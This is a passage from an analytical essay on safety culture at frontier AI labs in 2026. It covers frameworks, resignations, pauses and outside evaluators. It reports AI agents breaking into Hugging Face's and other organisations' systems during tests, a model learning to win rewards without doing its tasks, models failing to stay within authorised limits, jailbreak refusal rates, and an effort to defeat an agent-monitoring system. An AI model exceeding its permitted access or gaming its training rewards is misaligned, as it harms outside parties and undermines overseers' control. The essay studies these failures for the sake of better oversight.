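Grassley tried to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not agreed on that either by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Many have promised to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame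 and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's future AI policy as unclear.

Even under a good law, a dismissed researcher might spend two years in court before winning compensation, and the lab would have released several more models by then. The law could still help earlier by making executives more careful about whom they dismiss and how they explain the dismissal.

### What departures reveal

Employees who resign over safety are not a representative sample of a lab's staff. Someone who thinks a lab handles safety well has no reason to resign over it and write an essay, so a collection of farewell letters will make the lab look worse than a staff survey would. People who leave may also have personal grievances, a new employer or a cause to promote. A large lab will also have more protest resignations than a small one with the same culture. If one employee in 500 resigns in public protest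 each year, a lab with 5,000 employees will have ten such resignations and a lab with 500 will have one.

The number of protests is also misleading in the way Edmondson's error counts were. OpenAI's former staff criticised the company much more openly after May 2024, partly because they no longer risked losing their equity. A lab whose former employees never complain may be well run, may have hired few people who care about safety, or may be more effective at keeping them quiet.

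A departure is better evidence when the person leaving names a decision that others can check, gives up something valuable, or has support from colleagues who stay. Kokotajlo risked a fortune and described contract terms that journalists then verified. Coxon had the support of colleagues, but his sacrifice can't confirm his central claim, which was a forecast.

Resignations also change the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about quality leave a failing organisation, it also loses their complaints. OpenAI after the 2023 crisis fits this rather well. The publication Transformer listed eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left by May 2024. At least four of them appeared not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although about 95% of the staff had. A random group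 of eight employees would, on average, include fewer than one who hadn't signed.

Transformer chose the eight for their views rather than at random, and OpenAI had dismissed two of them. But whether they resigned or were dismissed, the company had fewer people willing to disagree with its chief executive within six months of his return. Hirschman also saw that employees' complaints can be more effective when they might leave, because managers listen to people they are afraid to lose. Employees lose that influence when they leave. Coxon's warning reached far more people after he resigned, but only the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed can still refuse to work on Anthropic's next model.

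## Whether written safety rules held when they were costly

A frontier safety framework is meant to stop a dangerous model without anyone having to resign over it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Keeping such a promise requires no sacrifice until a valuable model meets the conditions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to choose between their plans and their safety rules, or came close to having to.

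### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. It deals with severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented threat, so it also needs safeguards during development.

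A decision about a release goes through five stages:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They have chosen scores in advance that would suggest it may have crossed a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first, for example by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the planned safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
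4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Under the framework, leaders can decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster" a release. Its recommendations should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The test scores don't determine the decision either, because they are only evidence for the group's judgement.

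Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar process. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts draft the report, and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release.

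| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees the decision | Board committee, which may review it | Board and trust, which hear of it afterwards |
| Who can change the rules | Chief executive, on the group's advice | Board, after consulting the trust |

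The power to change safety rules matters most when following them would hurt the company. OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the safety framework that limits him unless the board steps in, while Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval before making changes.

Anthropic's policy makes an exception when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other labs' models pose similar risks. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report, so the trustees can block it directly rather than through the directors they elect. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that in April it also gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so these rights are less secure than the trust's power to elect directors.

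OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The framework doesn't require the board to approve the change.

### The people who run OpenAI's process

Because this process relies so heavily on judgement, its results depend on who runs it. OpenAI created its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 after about eight months and became what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk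 Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

A company spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework and was now working on other things he was excited about. OpenAI had brought all governance of these risks under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. Several teams handled other preparedness work. The spokesperson said the group's one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

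This explanation is plausible, and Candela's announcement was cheerful. But a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Another said it was hard, even from inside, to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and whether it had kept those promises. These are anonymous opinions, but the second describes a practical problem, because staff can't report a broken promise if they don't know what was promised.

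OpenAI's Preparedness team had two heads in its first 16 months, a much faster turnover than in the US Navy's reactor programme. After OpenAI disbanded the team in the summer of 2026, the advisory group remained, but its members can be sure of a second year only if the leaders whose plans they review reappoint them.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if those measures weren't ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the promise.

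Anthropic kept the protections it already had. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it moved some stronger ones, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would follow these only if others did, or if it had a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason was that one careful company can't make the industry safe. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument holds only if pausing would raise the risk from other labs by more than it would reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models. If releasing a model added two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and pausing raised the risk from other labs by one point, pausing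 would still make the world safer. Nobody can measure either number, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in overestimating the increase in risk from other labs.

Another of Anthropic's reasons, though a less obvious one, was that a rule requiring a pause when a model crosses a threshold gives the company a motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Without the threat of a pause, staff may describe the danger more honestly. Anthropic must now say in its new Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if it releases the model anyway.

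On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its new model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing it would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. The timing looks suspicious. Anthropic was already publishing a similar report voluntarily, so it probably didn't change the rule just to avoid that work, but the old policy would have required more of later models.

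Anthropic had changed its rules at convenient times before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the permitted interval from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were poor tests. In May 2025, the month it first deployed models with its stricter safeguards, it exempted more kinds of insider threat from the accompanying security standard. Anthropic published every change, and each has a reasonable explanation, but it repeatedly changed its rules when they conflicted with its work.

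Semafor reports that a board member defended the new policy, writing that the company should respond flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Directors chosen by the trust did not yet hold a majority. There is no public sign that the board or the trust objected, probably because their members agreed with the executives.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the change. They worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that admitting high risk in a report would cause far less alarm than a pause. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

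They later became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use an exception, or drop it openly, and that dropping it openly was the most honest option. A footnote in the old policy allowed an exception if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

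If they were right, the promise was a rule that leaders did not support. But even a promise that a company will probably break has some value, because the company has to break it publicly, over a particular model. Anthropic avoided having to do this by dropping the promise in advance. According to its own policy, the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

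Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or if every competitor close to it has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race with one careless competitor, when a lab will be most tempted to cut corners. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to its leaders.

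### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already addressed the danger when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI had been treating its most capable models as High in cybersecurity since February. For such models, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. It is debatable whether a test counts as large-scale internal use.

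OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI knew how to stop such an attack but gave its own tests weaker protection than its products.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for how reliably models respect limits. Smaller-scale work then resumed under tighter controls, but the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one only on 28 August. OpenAI has not said what the delay cost. Its expensive computers were free for other work in the meantime, but a few weeks can determine which lab has the best model.

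*Path to Astra* doesn't attribute the pause to a particular rule or say who ordered it. The harm to another company and the public's knowledge of it explain the pause better than the framework or the company's culture does. If executives dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring, as the House Democrats' letter alleged, then the company declined to slow down before the attack and stopped some of its training afterwards. The framework was the same both times, and the company's values can't have changed much in between.

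### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. It released Astra two days later.

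In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also states that OpenAI expects to update it before any model gets that far. *Path to Astra* describes the new safeguards in some detail but mentions no updated framework. By its account, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which is less than a complete halt.

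OpenAI can reasonably answer that it followed the framework's advice to start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. By the time it declared Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so it had no reason to halt. But a lab never has to halt if it builds its safeguards before declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders would need to know what training continued between 7 August and 1 September to judge whether the rule constrained OpenAI.

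The rule affected what OpenAI sold. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Software companies that build on Astra would only see that a flagged task had stopped. Customers dislike such interruptions, so OpenAI accepted a commercial cost before anyone had misused the model.

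OpenAI wanted to release Astra, and most of its evidence that the safeguards work comes from tests it designed itself. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor refused 59%. About one attempt in 12 got past Astra's own training, though other protections might have caught it. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but a model can behave better in a test than it does in use.

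OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Crossing the company's highest threshold had delayed and limited the product but had not stopped it. The framework allows this because the threshold requires sufficient safeguards, not a permanent ban.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company then paused outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic also stopped the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

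No capability threshold in Anthropic's policy required this. The version adopted in February had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that it also removed earlier references to cyber operations. Anthropic's leaders had to decide a case their rules didn't cover, as directors do in Kreps's theory of culture. They chose to stop after harm had occurred, and they had looked only because another lab had failed.

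Their first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, so the company's ordinary monitoring had overlooked the break-in for about seven months. A second search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its account of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it signed an agreement with METR for an independent review in which employees may share confidential information. This is reasonably good evidence of honesty, because a company concerned only with its reputation would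 have had little reason to replace a mild explanation with a worse one. It is weaker evidence of caution, because these steps came after the incidents and could not have prevented them.

### What Anthropic did before it knew of any harm

The same August post describes costly decisions that Anthropic made before it had found any of the incidents:

- In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, because the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly.
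- In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. During the freeze, it removed more than 10% of the environments until staff had fixed them.
- In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their old work.

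The engineers made up between 3% and 6% of the staff, depending on how fast the company was growing. No threshold in the published policy required the steps, and no public scandal forced them. These steps are the best evidence in the record that a lab's habits can lead it to slow down before anything goes visibly wrong.

However, Anthropic also had selfish reasons for these measures. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and better security protects models that cost a great deal to build. All three measures would make sense to a well-run company that cared only about long-term profits. They are better evidence of Anthropic's patience than of whether it would give up a profitable release to protect outsiders. The company also published this history a month after disclosing the incidents, when it badly needed to look careful, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

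According to the post, Anthropic was also producing new training environments faster than its systems could check them. When automated monitors flagged a faulty environment, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warning as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in use. This resembles an early stage of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, although the reviewers may simply have been overloaded.

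Anthropic's policy promises to maintain filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations between its models and its contractors, about 400,000 a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so Anthropic may not have technically violated it, but a reader of the policy would have thought the filters covered more than they did.

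The public learned of this gap because Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report. The February rewrite, which removed the promise to pause, had also introduced these reports, and without them the failure might have stayed hidden.

### Stopping before harm and after it

The July and August pauses at both companies came after their models had broken into other people's systems. They show that a lab can stop expensive work for a few weeks when it has to without being ruined, but not that it would have stopped on a warning alone. Most companies in any industry will pause after a public accident, and NASA grounded the shuttle after both of its disasters.

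OpenAI limited Astra, and Anthropic took its measures in the spring, before the models concerned had caused any known harm. OpenAI's limits were partly due to a written rule, since the Critical label required stronger safeguards, and partly due to the attack in July, because OpenAI designed some of its tests of Astra around it. Anthropic's measures were due more to its managers' judgement.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, is potentially the most important case. Reuters reported in late September 2026 that the company had planned to release it in October but that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem itself and held back a finished or nearly finished product before customers could use it, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. Holding it back was a greater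 sacrifice than losing a few days of training.

Even so, the decision came only two months after the Hugging Face attack, and public exposure can change executives' calculations without changing their values. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a model costs $500 million and releasing it carries a 5% chance of a serious incident. If executives expect an incident to cost the company $2 billion, the expected loss from release is $100 million, so they release the model. After a public attack, with regulators and Congress paying attention, they may expect a second incident to cost $20 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion, so they hold the model back, even though the rule hasn't changed.

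If this is the explanation, OpenAI's caution will fade as people forget the attack. If the framework or the company's culture made the difference, OpenAI should still be holding back faulty models after a quiet year. The advisory group's records could help distinguish these explanations sooner, by showing how often before July it recommended a delay and how often leaders rejected its advice. OpenAI's framework promises employees a summary of the group's recommendations on capabilities and safeguards if they ask for one, but doesn't require the company to publish cases in which leaders overruled the group.

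## Whether outsiders can assess or require a safety culture

OpenAI's internal records would show how often its leaders overrule their safety advisers. In nuclear power and Dutch banking, outsiders have been reading records of that kind, interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings for more than a decade.

### How inspectors judge a nuclear plant

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, look for ten traits of a healthy safety culture, including a questioning attitude, leaders who act on their stated values, and an environment in which people raise concerns. Each trait comes with examples of observable behaviour. Under decision-making, for instance, staff should establish that an action is safe before they go ahead, rather than go ahead because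 nobody has shown it to be unsafe, as NASA's managers did before both shuttle accidents.

When an operator invites the IAEA to assess its safety culture, the team reads documents, gives staff a questionnaire, interviews them, runs group discussions and watches people at work. The assessors describe what they found before comparing it with a standard. Each method can correct the others. If 90% of staff agree in the questionnaire that anyone can stop a job, but nobody interviewed can remember anyone doing so, the assessors have learned something they would have missed with the questionnaire alone.

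The IAEA can only recommend changes. INPO has no legal power either, but its ratings affect what plants pay for insurance, and chief executives hear each other's ratings at a private meeting. Joseph Rees describes INPO's strongest intervention in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, told the owner's directors that the company's management was to blame, and the chairman and president soon left.

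The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never made a healthy safety culture a legal requirement. Its 2011 policy statement sets out expectations that it can't enforce directly. Its inspectors start with something that went wrong, such as a valve nobody repaired, and ask whether a cultural problem caused it, such as staff who had stopped reporting faults. If a plant's performance falls far enough, the NRC expects the owner to have a third party assess the plant's culture, then sends its own team to check that assessment.

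The NRC adopted much of this approach after a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's performance indicators had shown no serious problem. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC examined its safety culture before allowing it to restart. Owners lose money every day a plant is shut, so they have a strong reason to take such an examination seriously.

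Nobody has shown by experiment that these assessments prevent accidents. Emergency shutdowns at American plants have become much rarer since the 1980s, but equipment, training and ordinary regulation improved over the same years. The survey by Morrow and colleagues found that staff perceptions correlate with how well a plant runs. This gives inspectors a reason to look at culture, but it doesn't show that inspections improve culture.

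### Psychologists in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank began to supervise behaviour and culture in 2011 because it thought poor board decisions had contributed to the financial crisis. It hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its financial supervisors. They may reconstruct how a bank made one important decision, such as an acquisition, by reading the minutes and interviewing the participants separately. They also observe a board meeting, noting who speaks, who interrupts, and whether anybody changes their mind.

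The supervisors then tell the board what they saw. They might report that directors stop asking questions once the chief executive has given an opinion. The bank has to respond with a plan, and the supervisors return to see whether anything has changed. If nothing has, the central bank can take formal measures or reconsider whether a director is fit for the post.

Having a psychologist observe board meetings would be a good way to assess whether a lab's board can stop a release. An observer at the meeting where OpenAI's safety advisers discussed Astra would have learned more about the advisers' influence than anyone could from reading the Preparedness Framework. But directors may argue more than usual if they know a psychologist is watching.

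There is also little evidence on whether supervising culture works, and most of it comes from the supervisors and the banks they supervise. In 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, paid €775 million to settle a case over its failure to prevent money laundering between 2010 and 2016. Prosecutors said it had put business ahead of compliance. Supervisors were overseeing culture for most of that period and didn't prevent this failure, though they may have prevented others.

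### The European Union's code

The EU has gone furthest towards requiring a safety culture at AI labs. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies may show compliance by other means, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

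Companies that follow the code commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders clearly explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
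- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks.

These are examples, so a company doesn't have to satisfy all of them. It could meet the first and the sixth by sending two emails. The fifth is much more demanding, because an inspector could ask for the reports and check what happened to each.

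The measures next to this one concern structure and are firmer. A company can presume that it has allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. Hopkins recommended nearly the same arrangement for BP. The code also requires management to oversee the resources, including computing power, that people responsible for risk receive. OpenAI's Superalignment team could have appealed to such a rule when executives turned down its requests.

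### Grading the labs from outside

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two more checked them for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower.

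The companies that scored higher on this criterion did so for rather modest promises. Nvidia scored 75% for saying that it builds awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviews engineering teams about early warning signs and runs safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI got the same for stating in its framework that it may survey employees for their views on how AI will develop.

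Stelling and colleagues say that they scored documents, not conduct. A careless company with a well-written framework will therefore score higher than a careful one that publishes little. They give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although its framework promised to share test results. They also rated a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third of the twelve companies.

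The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and tries to look beyond their policies. Seven experts graded each company on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including research papers, press reports and, for five companies, answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI failed. On governance and accountability, which include a company's record on whistleblowing, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and xAI an F.

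The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose framework had scored 50% on risk culture. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not reliably reflect what those companies did.

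The index has weaknesses. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and companies gain credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A careful lab that disagreed with the institute would therefore lose marks. Each expert also decided how to weigh the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't trace why a company got a C instead of a B.

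Both ratings assess companies from the outside. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its external testing, a few weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. If two employees had already warned executives about poor monitoring, as the House Democrats' letter alleged, nobody could have learned that from published papers or a questionnaire the company filled in itself.

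### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 are meant to overcome this barrier. Outside testers had usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the danger often lies as much in how a company handles a model, including the company's safeguards and working habits, as in the model itself. A tester who sees only the finished model can't find out how the company responds when somebody reports alarming behaviour.

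*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended in September that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. The agreement was an advance, because none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

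| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest training run of its kind | One run in the first phase |
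| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six people for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's main arrangements for outside assessment at the end of November were all pilots, and thezvi observes that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would reveal more about its culture than any other part of an inspection. At Anthropic, METR is allowed to publish on the company's practices, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that staff may share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. The work METR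 had published on the two companies by early November was more technical. It included two reviews of chapters in Anthropic's August risk report and a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, which uncovered new weaknesses.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. The NRC's on-site inspectors at nuclear plants must leave a plant after some years so they don't grow too close to its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and agree on the terms with them.

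Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, which it will pay for the work and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should evaluate it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the open question was who would pay for such work.

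The White House accord of 29 September leaves these questions to the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which includes a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by choosing a friendly auditor or none at all.

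The audit duties in Illinois's SB 315 rest on legislation rather than companies' goodwill. How much such audits can reveal about culture depends on what the auditor has to check. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues rated promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor doing that kind of review could confirm that a safety team had filed its report on time without checking whether anyone had read it.

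### Paperwork or conduct

Requiring a safety culture could easily produce paperwork that has little to do with how a lab actually works. A lab that has to show a healthy culture will appoint someone to circulate the policy, run the training and file the survey results as evidence. If a regulator sets a pass mark for the survey, managers will learn how to reach it. Staff who see this may conclude that the company's safety work is a show for outsiders, which would make the culture worse than before.

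The best reply is that an inspector can ignore what the company says about its values and examine what it did. Three kinds of record would be especially useful:

- how long the company took to act on each hazard that someone reported;
- how often managers overruled a safety objection, and what reasons they wrote down;
- which releases the company delayed, for how long and on whose word.

An inspector can check a random sample of a lab's hazard reports instead of reading them all. If the lab ignores one report in ten, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that it ignored. The lab would also find it much harder to fake a history for every report than to write a good policy. But if it ignores only one report in a hundred, a sample of 30 will miss the problem about three times in four, and an ignored report could still concern a serious hazard.

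Companies can also manipulate these figures. Managers can shorten response times by closing reports without fixing anything, and make delays look generous by announcing dates they never expected to meet. The number of overruled objections will fall to zero if people stop objecting, much as the worse hospital units in Edmondson's study recorded fewer errors. A lab that overruled six objections last year and can explain each may well be healthier than one that overruled none. The inspector therefore has to choose the sample, read the original messages and talk privately to the people who wrote them.

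The EU code already requires some records of this sort. A company must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and keep the documents for at least five years. But the five days begin when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a lab that took about seven months to notice a breach, as Anthropic did with one of its break-ins, could still meet the deadline. An inspector who wanted to learn about the lab's habits would measure the time from the breach.

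Outsiders may find it easier to check a lab's conduct than its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the test. It is simpler to check whether a manager answered a warning within a week, and that check doesn't depend on the state of the science.

It is harder to say how much an assessment of safety culture should count. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their risks are below a set level, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major biological weapons threat, and listed safety culture among the possible evidence. But nobody can calculate how much a good record on hazard reports lowers such a probability. A regulator could more sensibly use the record to decide how much to trust everything else the company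 submits. If a lab habitually withholds bad news, the regulator should also trust its test results less.

An unfavourable assessment also needs to have consequences. The NRC could keep Davis-Besse shut until it was satisfied, and the Dutch central bank can question a director's fitness. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, examine a model or have it recalled. METR can publish an unfavourable report on Anthropic, but it can't delay a release. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, Amodei has since set out five things he wants AI legislation to include. Until a law gives some outsider the power to act on evaluators' findings, the executives being evaluated will decide whether to act.
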